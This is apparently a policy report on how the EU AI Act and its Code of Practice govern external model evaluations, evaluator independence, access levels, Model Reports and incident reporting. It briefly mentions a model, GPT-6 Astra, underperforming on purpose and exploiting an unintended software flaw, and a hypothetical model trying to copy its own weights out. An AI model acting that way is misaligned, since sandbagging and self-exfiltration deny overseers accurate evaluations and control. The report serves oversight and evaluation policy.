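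Still, some exception seems necessary. Vanschoren's review found that tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage, and few people outside the laboratories may be able to run them well. Without one, a provider could be unable to release a model simply because nobody suitable was free to test it. Smaller providers can ask the AI Office for support or resources.

### After release

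Measure 3.5 gives outside evaluators access to models already on the market, to help providers monitor them. Signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version on the market for the risk in question
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model
- the chains of thought of both versions, where available

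The most capable version may differ between risks. It might be a coding agent for cyber offence and a voice assistant for manipulation. Models that are similarly safe or safer for a risk are also exempt from outside evaluation for that risk.

Providers can grant access through a programming interface, on their premises, on hardware they supply or by publishing the model's parameters. They choose the evaluators, but must publish the criteria they use to assess applications. They may set stricter criteria for more dangerous versions, so they could admit fewer researchers to the helpful-only version than to the ordinary one. The Code sets no minimum number of researchers for either version and doesn't require providers to pay for the researchers' time.

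| | Before release (Appendix 3.5) | After release (Measure 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Tests for the full risk assessment | Monitoring of the model in use |
| Provider's use of test data | No storage or analysis without permission | Only to assess and reduce systemic risk, with no training on the data without permission |
| Protection from retaliation | None specified | Yes, under conditions |
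| Limit on delaying publication | None specified | Normally 30 business days |

Under Measure 3.5, signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators for their testing or for publishing what they find. A lawsuit would break that promise, as would closing a researcher's account. The protection lasts as long as evaluators:

- don't deliberately disrupt the model's availability without permission
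- don't deliberately access or use confidential user data unlawfully, and promptly delete any they come across
- don't deliberately use their access for activities that seriously endanger public safety or security
- don't use their findings to threaten anyone
- follow the provider's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities

That procedure can't let the provider delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (six weeks) after it learns of the findings, except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk. A longer delay would be reasonable if, for example, a researcher found a prompt that made a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, and the provider needed three months to fix it. But the provider is the first to judge whether a case is exceptional, and it may also want a delay to avoid embarrassment.

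The promise helps researchers who would otherwise risk breaching a provider's terms of use. However, it appears to cover only evaluators whom the provider has admitted, not everyone who tests the model from an ordinary account. Evaluators who test a model before release have to negotiate similar protection in their contracts, when the provider has the most to lose from a bad result.

### What counts as independent

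The Code's glossary defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organisation that does not depend on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates for finances, operations or management. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, with protections including contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies.

The definition is strict as written but hard to apply, because the Code does not say when a business relationship becomes dependence. Suppose an evaluator has an annual income of €4 million. If one provider pays it €200,000 for a test, it could lose that client and carry on. If the provider paid €2 million, losing the contract might mean dismissing half the staff. Financial dependence begins somewhere between these two amounts, so anyone applying the definition has to choose a threshold.

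An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the provider for access to the model. If it publishes a harsh report, it may not be invited to test the provider's next model, and it has few other providers to turn to. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement that the chairs drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties.

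The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, wrote AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has large loopholes. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under test, but does not expressly prohibit such a competitor from controlling the evaluator. It also allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

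Bak-Coleman illustrates the problem with an invented founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. One of the company's investors funds the organisation through their charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He also worries that a critical report would cost him future evaluations.

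Better rules could easily close some of these loopholes, for example by barring evaluators from taking a job with the provider for a year after the test. Evaluators' fear of losing future access is harder to address, because disclosing it doesn't remove it. A regulator could remedy this by assigning evaluators or guaranteeing their access. The Code provides for neither, and signatories select the evaluators both before and after release.

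Very strict rules would cause problems too. Many people who know how to test the most advanced models learned to do so at the companies that build them. If past employment or any payment disqualified an evaluator, fewer could take part. More signatories could then truthfully report that they had found nobody qualified, and their models would go without outside testing.

### The AI Office's scoring system

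The AI Office began building contacts with evaluators before the Code was finished. According to the European Commission, its Network of Evaluators brings together research institutions, industry and public bodies to improve the science of testing general-purpose models. People and organisations that took part in workshops in December 2024 or April 2025 became members if they agreed to join. *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that participants in the second workshop reviewed one another's evaluations to inform the Commission's later rules on testing. Membership does not show that an organisation is qualified or independent under the Code.

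The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), issued by the AI Office in June, invited experts to discuss independence and qualification requirements for evaluators hired by providers. Applicants needed experience of high-quality evaluations or a strong record of work on governing them. The discussion did not cover requirements for the scientific panel or for experts the Commission appoints to carry out its own model tests.

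At an online workshop on 15 July, the AI Office presented a proposal to score external evaluators on qualification and independence. The Office had selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 attended. Under the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should have expertise in the risk and the skills to test for it, and the provider should have no managerial, financial or operational influence over them.

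The scores would help the AI Office decide how far to trust an outside test when it judges whether a provider is complying with the Act. Suppose two evaluators both report that a model can't help with a cyberattack. If one has experienced hackers and no other business with the provider, its report deserves more weight than one from a general consultancy that earns half its income from that provider.

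Participants responded positively overall but raised some concerns, asked for clarification of the scoring system, and suggested criteria for measuring financial and management independence. Those two kinds of independence are the parts of the Code's definition that most need a clear cutoff, since evaluators can have many kinds of funding and ownership. The AI Office replied during the workshop and in a written report published on 21 October 2026. The European Commission describes the report as the AI Office's current view, which may change as the field develops.

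How the scores combine will matter as much as the individual criteria. If a system gave up to five points each for qualification and independence and counted only the total, an excellent team under the provider's control could score five plus one and tie with a team that scored three on both. A minimum score on each criterion would prevent that. Technical skill can't make up for a lack of independence, because a skilled team is also better at making a weak result look convincing.

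The October report doesn't create a licence for evaluators or change the Code. The AI Office says it aims to develop and communicate "(parts of)" a scoring system, which suggests that it may keep some of the system internal. That would make it harder for evaluators to arrange their finances to meet the thresholds, but also harder for providers to tell in advance whether the AI Office would accept their choice of evaluator. The question of which evaluators are acceptable is also arising outside the EU. Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

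### Levels of access

Even a skilled, independent evaluator can learn little from a few days of access through a chat interface. The Code requires adequate access but does not specify what counts as adequate for a particular test. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) tried to define adequate access more precisely by distinguishing access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

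With black-box access, evaluators send the model queries and read its outputs. They may also see its chain of thought, use a helpful-only version or switch off filters. They can find many dangerous abilities this way, but they can't see how the model produced an answer. The results depend heavily on which prompts they try. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable for detecting jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

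Grey-box access gives evaluators a limited view of the model's internals. They might fine-tune it on their own data, see some of its activations or read the probability it assigns to each possible next word fragment. Suppose a dangerous answer consists of three fragments, to which the model assigns probabilities of 10, 5 and 2 percent:

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001

If a model would give a specific dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only sample its outputs would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. An evaluator with access to the model's output probabilities can calculate that rate almost immediately. This method is less useful when the same dangerous advice could be worded in thousands of ways.

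White-box access includes all activations, gradients, logits and filters. Evaluators can also change the model's internal states and fine-tune it with their own training objective. This can reveal abilities that never appear in ordinary outputs, including ones the model may be hiding. Evaluators can work through a programming interface or at the provider's offices, so they don't need a copy of the parameters.

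Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and match each to a standard in the Code:

| Level | Model access | Examples of information | Time | Matching standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | System prompt, topics left out of the training data, list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Detailed test methods, settings for tools | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
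| AL3 | White-box | Full internal test reports, detailed breakdown of training data, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Beyond the state of the art |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates or models with low systemic risk, and AL2 for releases with significant jumps in capability. AL3 might suit models with step-changes in capability when the release decision depends on the tests. A provider can also mix levels, for example by giving white-box access but little information about its training data.

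The paper treats AL1 as the minimum under the Code, but that seems too low for many full assessments. If a provider's risk scenario involved attackers who could fine-tune the model, an evaluator who couldn't would struggle to meet the Code's standard for elicitation. Matching AL1 to the Code's minimum is the paper's interpretation, and the paper acknowledges that the Code leaves room for disagreement.

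### Rigour and security

Evaluators with more access are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. They are also less likely to exaggerate one, because they have more context and time to check surprising results.

Giving outside evaluators access also creates security risks. Researchers have shown that log-probabilities, a common form of grey-box output, can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture. White-box access could help someone reconstruct some of the parameters. A leaked set of successful jailbreaks would be useful to attackers, and an evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

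Charnock and colleagues argue that providers can probably manage these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts that close automatically, records of everything an evaluator opens, document rooms on company premises and non-disclosure agreements. Secure enclaves, which let outsiders run computations without seeing the underlying data, could allow deeper access, but they are still too cumbersome to use reliably at scale. All of this takes up the provider's staff time, often just before a release, so the paper also recommends appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation.

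Security is a good reason to control how evaluators work but a weaker reason to restrict them to ordinary queries, because a provider can return log-probabilities or run an evaluator's fine-tuning while keeping the parameters on its own servers. The Code also lets providers run background checks on contractors who might gain access to the parameters of unreleased models.

Extra time and deeper access can partly make up for each other. For example, access to the model's output probabilities gives more precise results from fewer samples, which helps when time is short. But a team with five days can make little use of a hundred pages of documentation, and a hidden backdoor is hard to find through queries alone, however much documentation the team has. In longer tests, the provider may keep changing the model during the 20 business days, so the results could describe a version that nobody ever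 uses.

### What outside evaluators have received

In practice, outside evaluators have often had less access than AL1. Charnock and colleagues reviewed public evaluation reports up to January 2026 and report that evaluators commonly had black-box access, limited information that they often couldn't verify, and days rather than weeks for testing.

Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a quarter of the 20 business days that the Code gives as an example. According to the paper, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic released that model in September 2025, after the duties had begun but before the Commission could enforce them. The 20 days are not a fixed minimum, so a week doesn't by itself prove a breach, but the provider would have to show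 that it was enough time to design, run and analyse the tests.

METR also had limited information. OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance is better than nothing, but an evaluator who receives only that can't check whether the internal tests were any good.

Outside evaluators sometimes had better access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of the filters that protect their models, along with details of how the filters worked and where they were weak. Companies had also previously let outsiders fine-tune models or view log-probabilities. The paper therefore calls AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading companies. It found no case of outside evaluators getting white-box access to a closed model, and no company appeared to have given them more than 20 business days.

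These findings come from public documents, so some evaluators may have had better access than the companies disclosed. They also describe the period before enforcement began in August 2026.

### Embedded evaluators

A more ambitious approach places outside evaluators inside the company. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 defines an embedded evaluation as one in which qualified independent evaluators remain external to the provider but get employee-like access to its internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. An ordinary evaluator might receive a nearly finished model for four weeks, whereas an embedded one could follow the model's development, read incident records and ask engineers why a test had failed.

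In September 2026, both evaluators and companies expressed support for embedding outside organisations. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, welcomed AI companies' calls to do so and linked to posts by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk.

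The letter asks every leading AI company to embed evaluators, provided that AI companies do not own or govern the evaluation organisations or have other significant business with them, and that no payment depends on the findings. Evaluators should also have full editorial control and be open about their methods, their access and the terms of their work. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.

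Embedding evaluators in the company would address many of the problems with time and information, but could make independence harder to maintain. Evaluators who spend months in a company's offices may come to see its staff as colleagues and adopt their assumptions. They would also rely on the company for computers, documents and introductions, which might count as operational dependence under the Code. The AI Office is considering safeguards such as rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods. Involving several organisations would also help, because one that had grown too close to the company would find it harder to explain why the others disagreed.

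The AI Office plans to discuss embedded evaluations at an online workshop in January 2027. The European Commission treats the criteria from the July workshop as a baseline and asks what else embedded evaluators would need. Its questions include whether they should see models that a company uses only internally, how long they should stay at the company, and who should settle disputes about the scope of their work. It also asks whether public qualification tiers would be useful and whether a regulator should grade evaluators.

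Publication may be the hardest issue to settle. Embedded evaluators would see far more confidential material than other testers, so companies would have more legitimate reasons to remove passages from their reports. One possibility raised in the call is to note in each report what the company removed and whether the omission affects the conclusions, so that readers would at least know if evidence against a reassuring finding had been left out.

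The Code doesn't currently require embedded evaluations. But it requires model evaluations to be at least state of the art, and the January workshop will examine the state of the art in embedded evaluations. If they work well at a few companies, the AI Office could start to expect them from others without changing the Code's text.

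## What providers must document and report

Outside evaluators see only part of a provider's work, so the AI Office relies mainly on providers' own documents. The AI Act and the Code require different documents for different readers. A company that builds a product on a model gets a general description of it, while the AI Office can read the detailed results of tests for biological weapons risks.

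| Reader | Document | When the reader gets it | What it covers about testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies building on the model | Downstream documentation (Annex XII) | Without having to ask | Type, source and preparation of test data |
| AI Office and national authorities | Technical documentation (Annex XI) | On request | Test data, plus evaluation methods and results for systemic-risk models |
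| AI Office | Model Report, from signatories with systemic-risk models | Normally by release | Results, methods and samples from relevant evaluations |
| The public | Summaries of the Framework and Model Report | If needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | High-level results |

### Documentation for every model

Article 53 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires technical documentation to cover a model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". Annex XI, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, lists the minimum contents. For models outside the systemic-risk class, the only item on testing is the test data, which a developer keeps out of training and later uses to check the model's performance. The provider must describe where this data came from, how much there is and how it was cleaned, but the annex doesn't list the resulting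 scores.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* is a template that signatories can use to cover the requirements for all general-purpose models. Its fields include test data, training compute and energy use, but not evaluation results. A provider that filled in every field would cover the annex but not clearly meet Article 53, which expressly mentions results, so a careful provider would attach them to the form.

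The form also gives each reader a different level of precision. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the AI Office would see both figures. National authorities would see only the order of magnitude of the training compute, 10^25, and a size range of 100 to 500 billion parameters. Companies building on the model would see the size range but no compute figure.

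Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025), national authorities must request this information through the AI Office, for example to investigate a recruitment tool that one company built on another's model. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and cover only what is strictly necessary. The AI Office can also ask for information that isn't on the form. It sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Future of Life Institute notes that the Commission can fine a provider for a deficient answer.

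Companies that build on a model get even less information about tests. *Annex XII* covers the type, source and curation of test data, but not evaluation results. A company that wants to use a model to summarise medical notes would learn from the standard documentation how much text the model can accept, but not how often it leaves out a patient's allergy. The company can ask for more information if it needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations or to comply with the Act. Signatories must normally answer within 14 days, though they can protect trade secrets. If the provider has never tested the model on medical notes, the company has to do so itself.

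Providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk class do not have to produce either set of documents. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, but neither covers testing. A company building on such a model may therefore receive no test information, although it can download the model and run its own tests.

### The Model Report

For systemic-risk models, Annex XI also requires a detailed description of the provider's evaluation strategies and results, including its criteria, metrics and method of identifying limitations. Where applicable, the provider must describe its adversarial testing. Both signatories and non-signatories must meet these requirements, but they only have to hand over the documentation on request.

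Commitment 7 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* requires signatories to send the AI Office a Model Report without waiting for a request. The report describes the model and its versions, the provider's risk analysis and safeguards, and how the provider intends the model to behave, including its system prompt.

The report must explain in detail why the provider considers the risks acceptable, how large its safety margins are and how it decided to proceed. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. For example, if a provider accepted a cyber risk because a filter blocked most attacks, one condition might be that someone publishes a reliable way around the filter. The AI Office can later check whether any of these conditions has occurred.

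The provider must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and explain:

- what the tests and tasks were, and how it ran them
- how it scored them
- how it elicited the model's abilities
- how the scores compare with human baselines, where applicable, and between model versions and test settings

OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-6 Astra show why the AI Office needs these details. Astra's virology score means little without the expert score for comparison. OpenAI also counted refusals as correct answers, and a reader who didn't know that could misjudge how the model did against OpenAI's marks.

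Requiring providers to report all relevant results makes it harder for them to report only a flattering one. Suppose a model's true success rate on a type of hacking task is 20 percent. If a provider ran five tests of 100 tasks each and reported only the lowest score, it would report about 15 percent on average. If a risk tier started at 18 percent, that choice could put the model below the tier. But the provider still decides which results are relevant, and the AI Office may not know about a test the provider left out.

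Signatories must attach any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The evaluators decide whether to publish their findings. If a signatory used outside evaluators, it must explain why it chose them, and if it used none, it must show that one of the exceptions applied. The signatory's own report must describe the access and resources that outside evaluators received, or the signatory can arrange for the evaluators to send this information directly to the AI Office. Information sent by the evaluators themselves would be more convincing if they had complained of too little time.

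In the report, the provider also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how future models may differ. It must also report developments that could change the wider risk landscape, such as a much more efficient design or written reasoning that has become harder for people to follow. The sharp drop in how often a monitor caught Astra underperforming on purpose seems to belong in this part of the report.

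### Random samples

Signatories must provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For a benchmark, a sample might be a question and the model's answer. For an agent task, it might be a trajectory, the full record of the model's actions over several hours. Signatories must also provide any other trajectories that materially inform the understanding of a risk. These could include the one from the test in which Astra exploited a software flaw from memory instead of the one it had been given.

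An official who didn't run a test can't tell from a low score whether refusals or technical faults caused it, but the outputs usually make this obvious. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that outside evaluators could use full transcripts to verify a company's results and spot incorrect methods.

The samples have to be random because a provider could otherwise choose examples that supported its conclusion. Readers can also use random samples to estimate how common a problem is. If the model misreads its instructions in three out of five, the problem is almost certainly widespread.

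Five samples are too few to find rarer faults, though. If a fault affects a share q of the test items, the chance that at least one of five random samples shows it is:

1 − (1 − q)^5

| Share of items with the fault | Chance of seeing it in five samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 5 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

The calculation assumes that the test is large and that the reader recognises the fault. A refusal is easy to recognise, but deliberate underperformance may look like an unintentional error.

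The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, so the first five work best as a quick check for serious problems. The Code doesn't specify how providers should draw the samples or prove that they were random. The AI Office could address this by choosing the item numbers itself when it asks for more samples.

### Deadlines and records

Providers must submit the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. The Code doesn't give the AI Office a review period or require its approval, so customers may start using the model before officials have finished reading the report.

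A signatory can delay the full report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The signatory must still send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the risk landscape. If a signatory released a model on Monday 1 March 2027, the full report could arrive as late as 22 March. Until then, the AI Office would have the company's reasons for accepting the risks, but not necessarily the test results behind them.

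Providers must update the report after each new full assessment, including the six-monthly ones for their most capable models. They must send each update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. For the steps before confirmation, the Code mostly requires a "reasonable amount of time", which leaves the timing open to dispute when new evidence is unfavourable to the provider.

Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. They must also keep earlier versions of the general model documentation until the end of that period.

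Signatories must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and why they chose particular methods. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that safety depends on choices such as when to stop testing and what counts as a conclusive result, and that providers don't have to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The Code partly answers this criticism, since a signatory should already have a record of its most important choices. But the AI Office has to ask for that record, and the Code doesn't list the decision to stop testing as one that every provider must explain.

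### Serious incidents

Tests before release can miss dangers that appear only in use, so Article 55 also requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

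Commitment 9 of the Code sets deadlines for the initial report:

| What the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

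Providers must report cyber incidents sooner than deaths, perhaps because an attack can spread before authorities know about it. Providers can miss the reporting deadlines only in exceptional circumstances.

The reporting deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, not from when the harm occurs. If attackers permanently damage a power station's control system on 1 March and the provider learns on 10 March that they probably used its model, it has until 12 March to report, even if it can't yet prove the connection. A company could avoid this deadline by never looking for such evidence, so signatories must monitor sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases. They must also tell users and other companies about any direct channels for reporting incidents.

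The initial report covers what happened, who suffered harm, how the model was involved, what the provider has done about it, and any recommendations for the authorities. A root-cause analysis can follow, with the relevant inputs and outputs and an explanation of how any safeguards failed. Until the incident is resolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, and the provider must keep the records for at least five years. Under the Code's recitals, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

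Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes a form whose fields match Commitment 9. The Commission said the form would make reporting more consistent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025).

The incident deadlines don't apply to near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. If a model tried to copy its own weights out of the company and a security control stopped it, the provider might have to update its Model Report but wouldn't necessarily have to file an incident report. When a serious incident does occur, the report must include data on any near misses that seem connected to it. This is a significant gap, because a near miss can reveal the same weakness as an actual incident. In *The EU AI Act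 Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) also warn that future incidents may not be reportable, though they consider a July 2026 incident that OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office to have been.

### What the public sees

The Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report must describe the risk assessment results and safeguards at a high level. The provider can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It doesn't have to publish the random samples or the full results, and it doesn't have to publish a summary for a similarly safe or safer model. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing the general model documentation.

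The AI Office receives unredacted Model Reports, except where national security laws require redactions. Article 78 of the Act requires recipients to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Companies can therefore hand over successful jailbreaks or transcripts of bioweapons tests without making them available to attackers. But outside researchers can't tell whether a Model Report is any good, or whether the AI Office challenged it.

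*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025), the third edition of an annual index, scores model developers on their openness. Companies tended to disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often said too little about their methods for others to reproduce the results. Third-party involvement was also weak, as was reporting on whether test questions had leaked into the training data. The five Frontier Model Forum members that were scored ranked in the middle of the index. Wan suggests that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

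*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 model cards, the documents that developers publish to describe their models. More than 90 percent covered technical categories, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. Its closer review of documents for Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 found major differences in scope, depth and structure. OpenAI's GPT-5 documents had the most extensive safety evaluation sections, which covered red-teaming by several outside organisations.

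These studies looked at public documents from before enforcement began, so they don't show what the AI Office now receives. But the details missing from those documents, such as test methods and the role of outside evaluators, overlap closely with what a Model Report must contain. That suggests the Code could give the AI Office information that companies rarely volunteer.

Officials may be unable to compare companies even when they have more information. In October 2026, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI, warned that providers use different methods, human baselines and reporting formats for biological risks. GovAI wants them to report biological uplift in a standard format. It also notes that evaluations have been less consistent in covering trusted access programmes, which change a model's risks by giving selected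 users different access from ordinary customers.

A possible starting point is STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed in consultation with 23 experts. It specifies how model reports should disclose evaluation results, and initially covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. A shared format would make omissions easier to spot. But *Evaluation Cards* warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present complete documentation as evidence of good testing. For example, a provider could fill in every field for a benchmark that was far too easy.

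### The burden on providers

This reporting takes staff time, and the Code's recitals state that risk assessment and mitigation merit "significant investment of time and resources". Reliable cost figures for reporting are hard to find, so any judgement about the burden must rely on indirect evidence.

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the recommended lengths in the Model Documentation Form add up to about 3,000 words. Gathering the facts may take much longer than writing them up, especially if nobody recorded the sources of the training data at the time. This matters most to small developers. Training a model with 10^23 operations takes about 56,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 at 50 percent utilisation. That would cost around €110,000 at an assumed €2 an hour, so a month of an employee's time would add noticeably to the total.

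A Model Report takes far more work, but it also describes a far larger project. At the same assumed price, 10^25 operations would cost about €11 million. Ten people working on the report for three months at €15,000 each per month would cost €450,000, or about 4 percent of the training cost. These staffing figures are invented, and a company with poor records or several versions of a model could need more. Still, reporting would become a major part of the budget only if the estimate were several times too low.

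The Code also makes reporting easier in some cases. A provider can refer to documents it has already sent and cover several closely connected models in one report. Small and medium-sized companies can provide less detail to suit their capacity, though most of the 5 to 15 providers that the chapter's chairs expected it to cover are likely to be large or well funded.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* documents that leading companies had voluntarily adopted some similar practices before the Code took effect. Their extra work is to add what a Model Report requires and their existing documents lack, though the paper doesn't estimate the cost. Companies that must also publish transparency reports in California can reuse some of the material.

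Complaints about delay and repetition deserve more weight than complaints about total cost. A company that releases new models every few weeks may have to prepare several reports in a short time, and lawyers and security staff may have to check each one. A standard format could reduce that work and make the reports easier to compare. Shortening the reports would save less, because the company would still have to run the tests and should already have the logs from which it draws its random samples.

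## The Commission's power to test a model itself

A Model Report is the provider's own account of its tests, so if officials doubt it, more documents from the same company may not settle the question. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model and test it, using its own staff or appointed experts. A provider that refuses access faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the Act's rules on evaluation.

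Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act set out the Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models, and Article 101 covers fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which is binding, contains the detailed procedure. It took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers did.

### From suspicion to sanction

Suppose a provider reports that its new model can't break into well-defended networks, but outside researchers claim that it can. The AI Office might notice the conflict on its own, since *Article 89* lets it monitor whether providers comply with the Act and follow codes of practice. A company that has built a product on the model could also complain. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires the company to identify itself and give enough information for officials to assess the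 claim. People with a professional connection to the provider can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

The AI Office prefers to start by talking to the provider. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough. The Act also lets the AI Office open a "structured dialogue" before it requests information, access to a model or changes to it. In the example, officials could ask how the provider elicited the model's hacking abilities and what tools the model had during the tests.

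If talks with the provider don't settle the matter, the Commission can use Article 91 of the Act to request the documents that the provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply on the provider's behalf, but the provider remains responsible for any errors.

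| Step | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Question the provider about its tests and safeguards | None; this step is optional |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | It needs them to assess compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Demand access to the model and test it | One of two legal grounds, after consulting the AI Board |
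| Measures (Article 93) | Require compliance or risk reduction, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently and has had a chance to respond |

The Commission can skip some of these steps. For example, it could fine a provider for a misleading answer without testing its model.

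Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, for instance by adding a filter, only if the Commission's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article attaches no such condition to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, so on a literal reading the Commission could demand a withdrawal without testing the model first. In practice, it would have difficulty showing that a withdrawal was necessary without strong evidence, and its own tests would be the most obvious source. The Commission can also request measures to comply with the duties in Articles 53 and 54, such as documentation, but Article 93 doesn't mention the evaluation duty in Article 55.

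The provider can also offer a solution. In the example, it might promise to restrict advanced hacking functions to customers whose identity it has checked. The Commission can make such a promise binding and end the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation by changing their behaviour, without a finding that they broke the law.

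### Two grounds for an evaluation

*Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for either of two reasons:

- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient
- to investigate EU-wide systemic risks from a systemic-risk model, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel

A compliance evaluation can cover any general-purpose model, but the AI Office must try to get the information from the provider first. A systemic-risk evaluation has no such requirement, and officials don't need to suspect a breach. For example, if researchers published a new way to make similar models design weapons, officials could test a model even if its provider had followed every rule. The AI Office also doesn't have to wait for an alert, because the Act says it may run these evaluations "in particular" after one.

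In both cases, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states but cannot veto the evaluation. Article 92 does not specify how long the consultation should last or whether it must happen at a meeting. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet next in early March. Waiting for a meeting could therefore delay an urgent test by more than three months. Consulting members in writing would avoid that delay.

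### Alerts from the scientific panel

Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The panel could therefore draw attention to an efficient or distilled model that is dangerous but below the compute threshold. An alert must set out the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

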